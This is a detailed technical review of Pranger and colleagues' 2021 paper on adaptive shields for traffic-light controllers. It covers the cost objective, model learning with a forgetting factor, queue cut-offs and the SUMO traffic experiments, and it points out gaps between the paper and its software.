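# "Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty" by Pranger and colleagues (2021)

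## What the shield is and what it optimises

A shield is a software component that sits between a controller and its environment. At each step it reads the controller's command and either passes it on or replaces it. Engineers use shields when a controller is too complex to test or verify as a whole, as controllers produced by machine learning often are. The shield can be much simpler than the controller, and engineers can compute it from a mathematical model of the environment and a precise statement of what they want to achieve. A shield computed this way relies on the model being accurate. *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (Pranger, Könighofer and colleagues, 2021) addresses the case in which the model is wrong from the start or has become outdated.

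Pranger and five colleagues, most of them at Graz University of Technology in Austria, posted a preprint in October 2020 and published the work at the American Control Conference in May 2021. They address shields whose models have become outdated. For example, if the model still contains heavy traffic from the north, the shield will keep forcing a green light for the north after the cars have moved elsewhere. They point out that this interference with the controller is unjustified and can make the junction perform worse. Their method observes the environment while the system runs, updates the model from the observations, and computes a new shield at regular intervals.

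### A junction as a decision problem

The controller in their running example is a traffic light program that commands green for one of two directions at each step. A state of the junction has five entries, (n, s, e, w, ctr). The first four count the cars waiting on the north, south, east and west roads, and ctr is the controller's current command, NS for north-south or EW for east-west. In the state (1, 1, 2, 2, NS), one car is waiting on each of the north and south roads, two are waiting on each of the east and west roads, and the controller is commanding green for north-south.

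The shield can now set the light to NS, which lets the command stand, or to EW, which overrides it. The junction then moves to a new state at random, as some cars leave, others arrive and the controller issues its next command. A model like this, with states, actions and probabilities of the next state for each state and action, is called a Markov decision process (MDP). A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. The shield is a policy for this MDP, and since the state includes the controller's command, it determines whether the command goes through for each combination of queues and command. Running the shield takes little more than looking up the current state in a table.

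Queues have no upper limit in principle, so the full MDP has infinitely many states. Pranger and colleagues compute the shield from a finite abstraction that caps each count. They also give each junction its own shield, even where one controller runs the lights of a whole city. Each local shield's model leaves out neighbouring junctions, which keeps the model small.

### From rules to costs

The first shields, introduced by Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) in *Shield Synthesis*, enforced rules. Their example was also a traffic light, at the crossing of a highway and a farm road, with three rules: the two roads must never have green together, both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must have red before green switches from one road to the other. The shield changes the controller's output only when that output would break a rule, and then as little as possible.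 Without this limit on interference, a shield could satisfy all three rules by always showing red to everyone.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) applied the idea to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a reward signal and may try harmful actions while learning. They wrote the rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always or never happen, and computed the shield by solving a game between the system and its environment. The system loses if it reaches an unsafe state, so the shield has to account for the later consequences of each action. For example, a car heading for a cliff has to slow down long before the edge, because beyond some point no action prevents the fall.

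When a shield enforces a rule, it is clear when to intervene. There is no such clear moment when the aim is to avoid long queues, because one more red phase for a crowded road breaks no rule and the harm it does is a matter of degree. Avni and colleagues proposed shields for this kind of objective in 2019, and Pranger and colleagues name that work as the closest predecessor of their own. These quantitative shields minimise a weighted average of two costs, one for poor performance and one for overriding the controller. Avni and colleagues treated the controller as an adversary and derived the shield from a two-player game with chance, in which the controller issues whichever command raises the cost most, the shield responds, and chance determines how the cars move. If the traffic model is right, the average cost cannot exceed the value of that game, whichever controller an engineer later attaches.

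Pranger and colleagues model the controller's commands as random rather than adversarial. They start with assumed probabilities for the next command and later update them from observations. For example, a traffic light program might change direction every 20 steps. The MDP's state records the current command but not how long it has been in force, so the model treats the program roughly as if it changed direction with probability 1/20 at each step. Only the shield has choices to make, so finding its best policy means solving an MDP instead of a game. In their timings, this is faster by orders of magnitude. The shield needs that speed because engineers mean to recompute it during operation.

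Computing the shield from probabilities gives up the worst-case guarantee. A shield computed against an adversary has a bound that holds for every controller, whereas one computed from probabilities is optimal only for a controller that behaves as the probabilities describe. This tradeoff looks good for a traffic-light program with a regular cycle. It looks weaker for a learned controller whose commands may follow a different pattern in traffic it never met in training, because the method then has to rely on its updates to capture the change.

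### The weighted average cost

The performance cost, c1, is what the shield pays for a bad state. In the main traffic experiments it is |max(n, s) − max(e, w)|, the gap between the longest queue in one direction and the longest in the other. The state (1, 1, 2, 2, NS) costs 1, and (6, 2, 1, 0, NS) costs 5. The interference cost, c2, is zero when the command stands and a fixed amount when the shield overrides it. A weight γ between 0 and 1 sets how much the first counts against the second, so that each step costs

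γ · c1 + (1 − γ) · c2.

The shield minimises the long-run average of this quantity, also called its mean payoff. This is the limit of the expected total cost over n steps, divided by n, as n grows without bound. Pranger and colleagues write in their introduction that their shields "maximize" the objective, but the formal definition minimises a cost. In a finite MDP, at least one policy that assigns a fixed action to each state attains the minimum, so the computation can ignore policies that use memory or randomness.

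In an invented example with γ = 0.5, the shield can follow one of two policies. Under the first, it never interferes and c1 averages 8. Under the second, it overrides the controller in 30% of steps and c1 averages 2. The shield minimises the weighted sum of c1 and the penalty for overrides, which is 0.5 × 8 = 4 per step under the first policy. If each override carries a penalty of 5, the sum under the second policy is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 5 = 1.75, so the shield should interfere. With a penalty of 20, the second policy also gives 1 + 3 = 4, and with any higher penalty the shield should not interfere. Lowering γ has the same effect as raising the penalty. With the penalty back at 5, a γ of 0.2 makes both sums 1.6. Pranger and colleagues can therefore hold γ at 0.5 in their experiments and vary only c2.

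The average also includes delayed effects. An override with a high immediate penalty may stop a queue from building up, and the later imbalance it prevents counts in its favour when the optimal policy is computed.

Pranger and colleagues describe the result as "maximal performance with minimal interference", which is generous, because minimising a weighted sum yields a compromise between the two. No other policy lowers one of the two averages without raising the other, but many policies have that property, and the designer chooses among them by setting γ and c2. Neither average measures what matters most to a city, the total waiting time of all cars. The controller in the example is meant to reduce that time, and balance at one junction is a stand-in for it. Pranger and colleagues expect interference to help the controller where the shield's aim is close to its own, especially in unusual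 situations, but warn that it may damage the controller's objective where the aims differ.

### Average cost and the chance of disaster

The objective does not specify any event that must never happen. This omission is easy to miss in the traffic example, because the shield can only choose between NS and EW and so cannot show green to both directions. In another application, assigning an enormous finite cost to a crash would not rule it out if the crash happens only once. A cost of one million, spread over a billion steps, adds 0.001 to the average, and in the limit it adds nothing. The same is true of any finite cost, however likely the crash is. A policy that is sure to cause one crash can therefore have the same long-run average as a policy that never causes any, so a low average does not limit the probability of a disaster. *Beyond discounted returns* (2023), a study of decision processes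 with uncertain models, lists as an important limitation that the average "ignores any reward obtained in finite time".

A designer can make a crash affect the long-run average by modelling it as a state that the system never leaves and that costs C at every step. If no costs are negative, a policy with long-run average cost v then has a probability of at most v/C of ever crashing. But the designer has to choose to model crashes this way, and the traffic models contain no such state.

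Another family of shields limits the risk directly. A probability-threshold shield starts from a set of unsafe states, a horizon of h steps and a tolerated risk θ. For each action a in the current state, it computes the chance of staying safe for h steps after a, assuming the safest possible behaviour from then on. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) defines the shield as allowing a if that chance is at least 1 − θ. If no action qualifies, the shield allows those within a small margin of the safest one. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) gives a code example that allows an action if some way of continuing keeps the risk over 15 steps to 5% or less.

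The two designs can treat the same command differently. A threshold shield lets a wasteful command through if it is safe enough, because it ignores queues. A quantitative shield may override a harmless command to even out the queues, and may pass a dangerous one if the danger adds little to the long-run average it minimises. The designers knew both options. Jansen, Könighofer and Bloem, three of the six authors, had already worked on risk limits. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018) block an action when its risk is too high relative to the safest action available. In *TEMPEST*, a paper on a software tool that computes shields, Pranger, Könighofer and colleagues (2021) call shields with a probability threshold "safety-shields" and those that minimise a long-run average "optimal-shields". They place the earlier traffic light shields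 of Avni and colleagues in the second group.

However, a threshold shield can let the total risk exceed the threshold. At each step, it checks an action on the assumption that all later actions will be as safe as possible. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* by Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) illustrates this with a four-step process in which a risky action leads to a bad state with probability 0.1 and a safe action never does. The designer wants the total risk to stay at or below 0.1. At every step the shield allows the risky action, because safe actions could follow it. An agent that takes the risky action all four times has a total risk of 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

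Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that no shield design avoids this difficulty entirely. In their counterexample, the system enters one of two branches with equal probability, each branch offers an action that leads to disaster, and the permitted risk is one half. A policy that takes the fatal action on only one branch is within the limit, while a policy that takes it on both is certain to fail. A shield observes only the branch it is on, so to be safe it has to block the action on at least one branch. It then interferes with a policy that takes the action only on that branch and is therefore within the limit. So a shield can guarantee an overall limit on risk only by sometimes blocking agents that would have respected it. The threshold at least quantifies the risk of each action, unlike an average cost.

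Among all policies for the current abstraction, the shield is guaranteed to have the lowest expected long-run weighted cost. This guarantee assumes an endless run with fixed probabilities, whereas each shield is used only until the next update replaces it. The objective contains no requirement that a system must meet, such as a limit on queue length or on the probability of an event. At a junction with more traffic than it can carry, even the lowest available cost may be very high. The stated aim in the abstract of *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty*, to ensure that an agent will "strictly adhere" to safety and performance requirements at run time, is therefore hard to accept as written.

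How well the guarantee holds on the road depends on how accurately the model describes the traffic. Suppose the traffic at the invented junction has shifted, so that c1 stays at 8 even when the shield overrides the controller in 30% of steps. Under the old model, with γ = 0.5 and a cost of 5 per override, the shield is still optimal, at 1.75 per step. Its actual cost is 0.5 × 8 + 0.75 = 4.75 per step, compared with 4 for the controller without a shield.

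## How the shield's model is updated

Pranger and colleagues update the model while the junction is operating to keep it close to current traffic. At every step, a monitor records the current state, the light setting and the next state, and the program uses this record to adjust the probabilities in the full, infinite model. Every t steps, the program also checks whether the queues have outgrown the caps in the finite abstraction and raises the caps if they have. It then builds a new abstraction from the full model and computes a new shield, which immediately replaces the old one. In the traffic experiments, a step is one second and t is 500, so the program replaces the shield every eight minutes or so, starting at step 1,000.

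The loop needs a model to start from. The team set the initial probabilities for the experiments from the known traffic density and the length of the controller's green phases. They also propose a generic starting model in which all changes are equally likely, so that engineers could install the same shield at any junction and let it adapt. Such a shield would not override the controller at first, because its model would predict the same queues whichever road has green, and an override would incur its penalty without any benefit.

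### Learning the probabilities

The program learns only the probability of each transition. Pranger and colleagues assume that the designer already knows which transitions are possible. In their example, each of the four queues can grow by one car, shrink by one or stay the same, and the next command is either NS or EW. That gives 3⁴ × 2 = 162 possible successors for each state and light setting. The one-car limit simplifies the example, and the method requires only that the number of successors be finite. The program cannot learn about transitions outside the limit the designer picks.

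For the estimates, they follow Chen and Nielsen (2012), in *Active Learning of Markov Decision Processes for System Verification*, who learn models of software systems from observed behaviour. For each pair of a state and an action, the program keeps a list of positive numbers α₁, α₂, and so on, one for each possible successor. These numbers act as counts, and the estimated probability of successor j is its share of the total:

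α_j / Σα.

In Chen and Nielsen's version, each observation adds 1 to the count of the successor that occurred. The counts are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how plausible each possible set of transition probabilities is. After each observation, Bayes' rule gives another Dirichlet distribution, so the update requires only addition. The counts all start at 1, which expresses the assumption that all successors are equally likely.

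Plain addition works badly when traffic changes. After 1,000 observations of a quiet road, 100 observations of a busy one barely move the estimate. Pranger and colleagues therefore multiply all the old counts by a forgetting factor λ, a number below 1, before adding the new observation:

α_j ← λα_j + δ_j,

where δ_j is 1 for the successor that occurred and 0 for all others. The rule comes from Bertuccelli and How, in *Estimation of Non-stationary Markov Chain Transition Models*, a conference paper of 2008. They started from the Kalman filter, a method for tracking a changing quantity through noisy measurements. Engineers often keep such a filter responsive by inflating its uncertainty before each measurement, which gives the new data more influence. Bertuccelli and How showed that dividing the variance of a Dirichlet estimate by λ has almost the same effect as multiplying its counts by λ.

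Pranger and colleagues work through one update with λ = 0.9. The junction is in state (1, 1, 2, 2, NS), the shield does not override the command, and all 162 counts are 1. The two cars on the north and south roads leave, so the next state is (0, 0, 2, 2, NS). Its count becomes 0.9 + 1 = 1.9, and each of the other 161 counts falls to 0.9. The counts now add up to 146.8. The estimated probability of the observed transition rises from 1/162, about 0.006, to 1.9/146.8, about 0.013, while each of the others stays at about 0.006.

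### How much the program forgets

After many updates, the total of the counts settles at 1/(1 − λ), the value that the rule leaves unchanged. The latest observation contributes 1 to this total, so its weight in the estimate is 1 − λ. Each earlier observation has λ times the weight of the one after it. With λ = 0.9, the latest observation has a weight of 0.1. The traffic experiments use λ = 0.3, which gives the latest three observations weights of 0.7, 0.21 and 0.063, or about 97% of the total weight.

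This is very little evidence for estimating a probability. Suppose a state and action lead to either of two successors with equal chance. Once the initial counts have faded, the estimate is always at least 0.7 for the successor that occurred last and at most 0.3 for the other. Each estimate jumps back and forth across the true value of 0.5 and is always off by at least 0.2.

Bertuccelli and How tested much higher values of λ, from 0.85 to 0.95, on a system whose transition probabilities switch at an unknown moment. The mean absolute error fell from 0.215 at λ = 0.85 to 0.156 at λ = 0.95, so even within that range faster forgetting made the estimates worse. They also proved that the uncertainty never shrinks to zero while λ stays constant below 1. The estimate converges only if λ approaches 1 over time, but then the program gradually loses its ability to react to new changes. Pranger and colleagues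 acknowledge this tradeoff and keep λ constant.

One advantage of a low λ is that it quickly removes the influence of the starting assumption. With 162 initial counts of 1 and λ = 0.9, those counts still make up about 90% of the total after ten observations of the same state and action. With λ = 0.3, they make up less than 0.1%. If most states come up only a few times, a high λ would leave the model close to its starting assumption.

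Pranger and colleagues call λ the "learning rate", but a higher λ makes old observations keep their influence for longer, so the model adapts more slowly. The name is confusing because a higher learning rate usually means faster learning.

Under the rule as written, the counts for a state and action also fade only when the junction is in that state and the shield takes that action. If a combination last occurred before the morning rush, its estimate still describes the traffic of that time, even hours later. Estimates for combinations in which the shield overrides the controller are especially likely to become outdated, because the program observes the result of an override only when the shield makes one. Chen and Nielsen address limited data by choosing the actions from which they expect to learn most. A shield cannot choose its actions this way, because every override carries a penalty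 and affects real traffic.

The program computes a shield from the estimated probabilities alone, ignoring how reliable they are. For example, counts of (1, 1) and (100, 100) both give an estimate of 0.5. The standard deviation of that probability is about 0.29 under the first Dirichlet distribution and about 0.04 under the second, but the resulting shield is the same. Later methods replace the single number with an interval.

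### Capping the queues

The abstraction makes the infinite model finite by setting a cut-off k for each queue and treating every longer queue as if it had exactly k cars. States that become identical merge into one, and the program adds the probabilities of reaching them. Suppose the cut-off is 3 and three cars are waiting on the north road. In the full model, the next count is 2 with probability 0.2, 3 with probability 0.5 and 4 with probability 0.3. The abstraction has no state with four cars, so the state with three gets a probability of 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8.

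The merging applies only to where a transition ends. From there, the abstraction uses the full model's probabilities for a queue of exactly three cars, even if eleven are waiting. In the abstraction, a queue of eleven can therefore drop to two in a single step. Any counts the monitor has recorded for queues of eleven stay in the full model and, until the cut-off rises, do not affect how the abstraction continues from such a queue.

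A low cut-off can also leave a traffic jam out of the performance cost. Suppose the queues are (3, 3, 11, 4), with eleven cars on the east road. The longest queues in the two directions are 3 and 11, so the true performance cost is 8. At a cut-off of 3, the shield treats the queues as (3, 3, 3, 3) and the cost is 0, the same as for a balanced junction.

| Cut-off for all four queues | Queues as the shield reads them | Performance cost | States in the abstraction |
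|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | (3, 3, 3, 3) | 0 | 512 |
| 6 | (3, 3, 6, 4) | 3 | 4,802 |
| 10 | (3, 3, 10, 4) | 7 | 29,282 |
| 11 | (3, 3, 11, 4) | 8 | 41,472 |

With the same cut-off k for every road, each queue has k + 1 possible values and the controller has two possible commands, so the abstraction has 2(k + 1)⁴ states. Raising the cut-off from 3 to 10 makes the model 57 times as large.

The cut-off also limits how much the shield can gain by interfering. At a cut-off of 3, the performance cost cannot exceed 3, so with γ = 0.5 an imbalance adds at most 1.5 per step to the weighted cost. An override with c2 = 9, the highest penalty in the single-junction experiment, adds 4.5. It is worthwhile only if it saves the equivalent of three steps at the maximum imbalance, even though the real imbalance might be several times larger than the model can represent.

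Pranger and colleagues start with cut-offs of 3 and let the program raise them. At each periodic update, the program finds the longest queue on each road during the last t steps. If that queue is longer than the current cut-off, its length becomes the new cut-off. The cut-offs never decrease, so the model stays large after a single severe jam, even if the road is then quiet for months.

Using a separate cut-off for each road limits the growth in the number of states. One shield in the experiments ended with cut-offs of (8, 7, 11, 4), which give 8,640 states. A uniform cut-off of 11 would give almost five times as many.

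### Deciding when to recompute

Computing a new shield is wasteful if traffic has not changed, so Pranger and colleagues propose checking whether the current abstraction still fits before replacing it. In principle, the program could run a statistical test on each state and action, comparing recent transitions with the model's probabilities.

A junction produces too little data to test each combination of state and light setting for a change. With a cut-off of 3, there are 512 states and two light settings, or 1,024 combinations. In 500 steps, the program collects on average less than one observation for every two combinations, and each observation can be any of up to 162 successor states. With a cut-off of 10, there are 58,564 combinations. Some states occur far more often than others, so a few tests might have enough data, but most could not distinguish a real change from chance.

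Pranger and colleagues suggest monitoring the average number of waiting cars in each lane, which pools the observations from all states into a few numbers. The program would compute each lane's mean over the first t observations and then apply a standard method such as CUSUM, which adds up deviations from the mean until they exceed a threshold. For example, suppose the mean is 4 cars. At each step, the program adds the number of waiting cars minus 5 to a running sum, resets the sum to zero if it becomes negative, and reports a change when it passes 20. A queue of 8 cars that lasts four steps brings the sum to 12, and the sum then falls back to zero as the queue clears. A lasting rise to 7 cars adds 2 per step and triggers the alarm at the eleventh step. After an alarm, the program computes a new mean from the next t observations.

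Average queue lengths depend on the lights as well as on how many cars arrive. A new shield that clears a long queue would lower the average and could set off an alarm even though the same number of cars is arriving. A false alarm only leads to an unnecessary computation. Missing a change would be worse, because the outdated shield would stay in place.

In the traffic experiments, the program recomputes the shield every 500 steps, so it does not depend on a check for changes. Pranger and colleagues plan to work on methods for detecting changes in the future.

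### The program behind the experiments

Martin Deixelberger, one of the paper's six authors, wrote the software for his master's thesis at Graz. His *Benchmarking for Adaptive Shielding* (2021) repeats much of the paper's description of the method and adds a detailed account of the code. The two documents differ in several places.

Pranger and colleagues write that they update their assumptions about the controller's behaviour at run time. According to Deixelberger, however, the program updates only the traffic probabilities and keeps the controller's fixed, because the experiments use static controllers. This is the most important difference between the paper and the program. It matters little when the controller follows a regular cycle, but the shield would need the missing update for a learned controller. The experiments therefore provide no evidence that the shield can adapt to a change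 in the controller.

The program may also store its estimates differently. In Deixelberger's diagram of the code, the part that represents the traffic has a single list of probabilities next to a list of lane names. This suggests a few numbers per junction, perhaps one for each lane, rather than separate counts for every state and action. This design would suit so little data, because every car that arrives would improve the estimates for all states. It would also change what λ = 0.3 means. If the program applies the factor once per update rather than once per observation, the last 500 steps together would have a weight of 0.7, which is far more reasonable than giving that weight to a single transition. The diagram does not show how often the program applies the factor.

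The cut-offs grow more slowly than the published rule implies. Under that rule, a cut-off should jump straight to the longest queue of the last 500 steps, but in the single-junction experiment no reported cut-off rises by more than one at a time. All four go from 3 to 4 at the first update, and two then go to 5. Queues could have grown at exactly this pace, but more likely the program adds one whenever a queue reaches the current limit. If so, a shield with a cut-off of 3 would need eight updates, or more than an hour of simulated traffic, before it could register all eleven cars in the example above.

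Deixelberger also describes a limit on how large the cut-offs can grow, which the published rule lacks. In an example with a street map imported from OpenStreetMap, the limit is six vehicles per lane. With that limit, the shield would register an imbalance of 3 in the hidden-queue example, however long the program ran.

To compute a shield, the program writes the abstraction to a file and starts Storm, a model checker (software that analyses mathematical models of systems). Storm finds the best policy, and the program reads it back as a table. The simulation pauses while Storm runs, which makes the results reproducible. At a real junction, traffic would keep moving, and the old shield would stay in use until the new one was ready.

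Sometimes Storm times out because the model is too complex. The program loads a new policy only when Storm succeeds, and after a timeout it locks the size of the state space. From then on, the cut-offs cannot rise even if the queues keep growing. Long queues make the model large, so a timeout is most likely in a severe jam, when an accurate count of the waiting cars matters most for the shield.

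## The traffic experiments

Pranger and colleagues tested the method in three traffic scenarios: a crossing where traffic shifts to one road, a part of Helsinki with a blocked highway, and a road network with buses. They used SUMO (Simulation of Urban Mobility), a program that simulates each vehicle, and computed the shields with Storm using value iteration, which repeatedly improves an estimate of each state's value until it settles. All simulations ran on a desktop computer with a 2.7 GHz processor and 7.7 GB of memory.

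Pranger and colleagues compare runs by the total waiting time of all cars over the last 100 one-second steps. Ten cars that stand still throughout add 1,000 seconds to the total. The shield balances queues rather than directly minimizing waiting time, so the experiments also test whether balancing queues shortens the wait.

### Traffic shifts at one crossing

The crossing has four roads with two lanes each. At first, cars arrive evenly on all lanes. After step 500, 65% of arriving cars come from the east, as might happen after an accident elsewhere. The controller is a fixed program that gives both directions equal green time, regardless of queue length.

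The team ran the crossing without a shield and with three shields, whose interference costs c2 were 5, 7 and 9. All three started with cut-offs of 3 and used λ = 0.3 and γ = 0.5, with updates every 500 steps from step 1,000.

Without a shield, waiting times are low until the traffic shifts and then rise steeply. Pranger and colleagues report that all three shields reduce waiting times "by orders of magnitude". They give only a plot, without exact figures, which Deixelberger reproduces with a logarithmic scale from 1 to 10,000. The shields with a higher c2 start to interfere later. The team reports that after several updates, all three reach the same waiting times and override the controller equally often.

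The size of the improvement depends partly on how long the simulation runs. If cars arrive faster than the fixed program lets them through, the queue keeps growing. With an excess of 0.1 cars per second, it reaches 100 cars after 1,000 seconds and 500 cars after 5,000 seconds. If a shield holds the queue at ten cars, the fixed program's queue is 10 times as long after 1,000 seconds and 50 times as long after 5,000. The result is therefore good evidence that the shields prevent a breakdown, but weaker evidence of how well they manage traffic at the junction.

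At c2 = 5, the cut-offs for the north, south, east and west roads grow to (8, 7, 11, 4) by step 4,500 and then stay there. The north and south cut-offs rise even though those roads now carry a smaller share of the traffic, probably because the shield keeps them at red for longer. At c2 = 9, the cut-offs are (10, 9, 13, 4) at step 6,000, and the east cut-off rose in the last 500 steps. Longer queues than before were apparently still forming under that shield, so the three shields may have differed by a few cars, which is hard to see on a logarithmic scale.

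### Why a higher interference cost delays the shield

The cut-offs limit how often an optimal shield can interfere. One policy open to it is never to override the controller. If every road has a cut-off of k, the imbalance in the model is at most k, so this policy costs at most γ · k per step. Let r be the long-run share of steps in which the optimal shield overrides the controller. Those overrides cost (1 − γ) · c2 · r per step, and the optimal shield cannot cost more in total than never interfering. Therefore

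(1 − γ) · c2 · r ≤ γ · k,

which at γ = 0.5 gives r ≤ k/c2. With cut-offs of 3, an optimal shield overrides the controller in at most 60% of steps at c2 = 5 and 33% at c2 = 9.

When the roads have different cut-offs, the largest one takes the place of k. It was the same for all three shields until step 4,500, which gives these limits:

| Step | Largest cut-off | Limit at c2 = 5 | Limit at c2 = 7 | Limit at c2 = 9 |
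|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 60% | 43% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 80% | 57% | 44% |
| 1,500 | 5 | none | 71% | 56% |
| 2,000 | 6 | none | 86% | 67% |
| 2,500 | 7 | none | none | 78% |
| 3,000 | 8 | none | none | 89% |
| 3,500 | 9 | none | none | none |

The limits hold in the shield's own model, but the shield may interfere more often at the simulated crossing, because the queues there may spend more time in the states where it overrides the controller.

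A shield could still be useful under the strictest limit. The fixed program gives east-west traffic a green light half the time, and overriding it in 33% of steps could raise that share to 83%. A tighter version of the argument explains more of the delay. At γ = 0.5, the optimal shield's overrides must reduce the average imbalance in the model by at least c2 · r. Raising the east-west share from 50% to 65% takes overrides in at least 15% of steps, so they must reduce the average imbalance by at least 0.75 cars at c2 = 5 and 1.35 cars at c2 = 9.

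With cut-offs of 3, a reduction of that size may be impossible because the model leaves out most of a long queue in the east. Pranger and colleagues give the same explanation, that the penalty for interference is too high until the abstraction counts the waiting cars accurately enough.

### A blocked highway in Helsinki

In the second scenario, most traffic in the simulated part of Helsinki uses a highway. The team blocked a section of it in the north-south direction from step 1,000 to step 6,000, so drivers took a detour over smaller roads. This drastically changed the traffic at six junctions, two on the highway and four on side roads. Each junction had its own shield.

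Traffic began to jam without shields, and adding them again cut the total waiting time of all cars in the area by orders of magnitude. This is the best evidence in the experiments for using separate local shields. A shield that ignores neighbouring junctions could move a jam to one of them, but then the total would not have fallen so far.

Pranger and colleagues write that the shields adapted "quickly" and that the costs were the same as at the single crossing. Deixelberger repeats the statement about costs, but the legend of his plot gives c2 as 1, 3 and 5. If the legend is right, the shields may have reacted quickly because overrides had a low cost. With cut-offs of 3, the limit k/c2 does not restrict a shield when c2 is 1 or 3.

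The two accounts also describe the lights as optimised for normal highway traffic. Deixelberger adds that software generated the lights' programs when importing the map, with fixed phases of 45 seconds. Such a program is much easier to outperform than one tuned by a traffic engineer.

The plot ends at step 6,000, just as the highway reopens. In the single-crossing experiment, the traffic changes once and does not change back. The experiments therefore do not test how well a shield with raised cut-offs and some outdated estimates performs when conditions return to normal.

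### Priority for buses

The third scenario uses a shield to add a feature that the controller lacks. The first four entries of the state now record how many seconds buses have waited on each road. In the state (0, 21, 0, 0, EW), buses on the south road have waited a total of 21 seconds and the controller is commanding green for east-west. The performance cost is the difference in bus waiting time between the two directions.

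The shields shortened the wait for buses and lengthened it for traffic as a whole. Pranger and colleagues expected this, since the shield's costs leave out cars. Neither account gives the size of either effect. Deixelberger plots bus waiting times on a scale up to 150 and car waiting times on a scale up to 10,000. If both scales are in seconds, a rise of 1.5% in a car total of 10,000 would cancel out a saving of 150 seconds for the buses. Counting people changes the comparison, because saving 150 seconds for a bus with 40 passengers saves 6,000 passenger-seconds. The experiment does not count passengers, so it cannot show whether giving buses priority is worthwhile.

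The cut-offs are a problem here. The team kept all other parameters the same, which implies that the cut-offs started at 3. If so, the shield could not at first distinguish a bus that had waited 3 seconds from one that had waited 21.

### The time needed to compute a shield

The team also timed the computation for a four-road junction with evenly distributed traffic and the same cut-off on every road. They compared their method with the one in *Run-Time Optimization for Learned Controllers Through Quantitative Games* (Avni, Bloem and colleagues, 2019), which treats the controller as an adversary. They stopped any computation after 900 seconds.

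| Cut-off | Earlier game method (seconds) | New method (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 14.3 | 0.079 |
| 8 | 377 | 0.124 |
| 9 | 632 | 0.158 |
| 10 | over 900 | 0.224 |
| 15 | not given | 0.993 |
| 30 | not given | 15.481 |

At a cut-off of 9, the new method is 4,000 times as fast as the earlier game method. Pranger and colleagues attribute the difference to the game, in which the program has to improve strategies for the shield and the controller in turn. The software probably also contributes, since the new method uses Storm and Avni and colleagues wrote their own solver. For a cut-off of 6, Avni and colleagues reported a computing time "in the order of minutes", while Pranger and colleagues list 14.3 seconds for the game method on a computer with the same processor and memory. The time for the game method therefore evidently depends a lot on the set-up.

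The new method's computation time grows roughly in proportion to the number of states. Doubling the cut-off from 15 to 30 makes the model 14 times as large and the computation 16 times as long. Even 15.5 seconds is short compared with the 500 seconds between updates.

However, the model in the timing test was probably simpler than the running example. At a cut-off of 30, the running example has about 1.85 million states with two light settings each. With up to 162 successors for each combination of state and setting, the model would have more than 500 million transitions. Storing an 8-byte probability and an 8-byte state number for each transition would take over 8 GB, more than the computer's memory. Either the model had fewer successors per state or Storm stored it in a compressed form.

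These times also make the low initial cut-offs hard to justify. If the timings carry over, the team could have started the single-crossing experiment with cut-offs of 10 and computed each shield in about a quarter of a second. The shields with a higher c2 would then probably have started much sooner.

### Conflicting settings

Pranger and colleagues report that the controller at the single crossing has a phase of 20 seconds for each direction, while Deixelberger reports 45 seconds. The two documents appear to describe the same runs, because their tables of cut-offs agree in every entry up to step 6,000. One of the phase lengths must therefore be wrong. A 45-second phase would change the chance of a new command at each step in the shield's initial model from 1/20 to 1/45.

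The table in the preprint continues to step 7,500, although the text describes a simulation of 6,000 steps. In the extra rows, the east cut-off at c2 = 9 rises from 13 to 14. Deixelberger ends the table at step 6,000.

The amount of traffic is also unclear. Both documents give an "arrival period of 1.5 cars per second", which confuses the time between cars with the number of cars per second. At 1.5 cars per second, the east road would receive about 3,500 cars an hour after the shift. A lane with permanent green lets through roughly 1,800 cars an hour, so the road's two lanes would need green almost all the time. One car every 1.5 seconds is more plausible, because the east road would then receive about 1,560 cars an hour, which a shield could clear while still leaving green time for the other direction.

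### How much of the gain comes from adapting

All the waiting-time plots compare adaptive shields with unshielded fixed-time lights. None includes a shield computed once and never updated, a comparison that some later studies make. The improvement therefore combines the benefit of having any shield with the benefit of updating it. The closest substitute is the period between steps 500 and 1,000 at the single crossing, after the traffic shifts but before the program recomputes the shield. That period is too short to show how an outdated shield would perform over the whole run.

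A fixed shield might have done well. Avni and colleagues trained several controllers on different mixes of main-road and side-road traffic, then tested them on mixes not used in training. A single fixed shield consistently reduced waiting times, although its model assumed evenly distributed arrivals. In a separate rush-hour experiment, penalizing queues on the busy road more heavily helped more than correcting the traffic probabilities in the model.

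In the adaptive experiments, Pranger and colleagues tried other values of λ at the single crossing and found only minor differences. With a larger λ, which makes the program discount old observations more slowly, waiting times fell slightly sooner. Changing the interference cost had a larger effect. They caution that a general conclusion would need more experiments in different settings.

Most of the gain may therefore come from the growing cut-offs rather than the probability estimates. The test of λ cannot establish this, because the program still learns at every value. A direct test would be to run the crossing once with fixed probabilities and growing cut-offs, and once with learned probabilities and cut-offs fixed at a high value such as 15. If the shield with fixed probabilities did equally well, the learning step would be unnecessary in this scenario.

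Comparing the shields with a fixed program also favours the shields, because after a large shift in traffic, almost any system that responds to queues should do better than one that doesn't. Many cities already use lights that extend a green phase while sensors detect approaching cars. A comparison with such lights would show whether a city gains anything from the shield's more elaborate model.

The shield's model also omits yellow phases and applies no penalty for switching the green light to another direction, while a real junction loses a few seconds at every switch. If overrides in the simulation skipped the yellow phase, the results overstate the benefit.

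Pranger and colleagues present learned controllers as a main reason for using shields, but they left testing them to future work. Deixelberger built an interface between a reinforcement learning agent and the software, but states that the agent was not active in the experiments. With a fixed program, the software can resume the normal schedule unchanged after an override. A learned controller would respond to the queues that the override had changed, so its next commands might be better or worse.

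The earlier shields did run with learned controllers. Avni and colleagues describe one controller that got stuck halfway through a simulation and kept the main road at red. A few overrides from the shield got traffic moving again. In their initial tests, the shields overrode the controller in well under 10% of steps for most cost weights.

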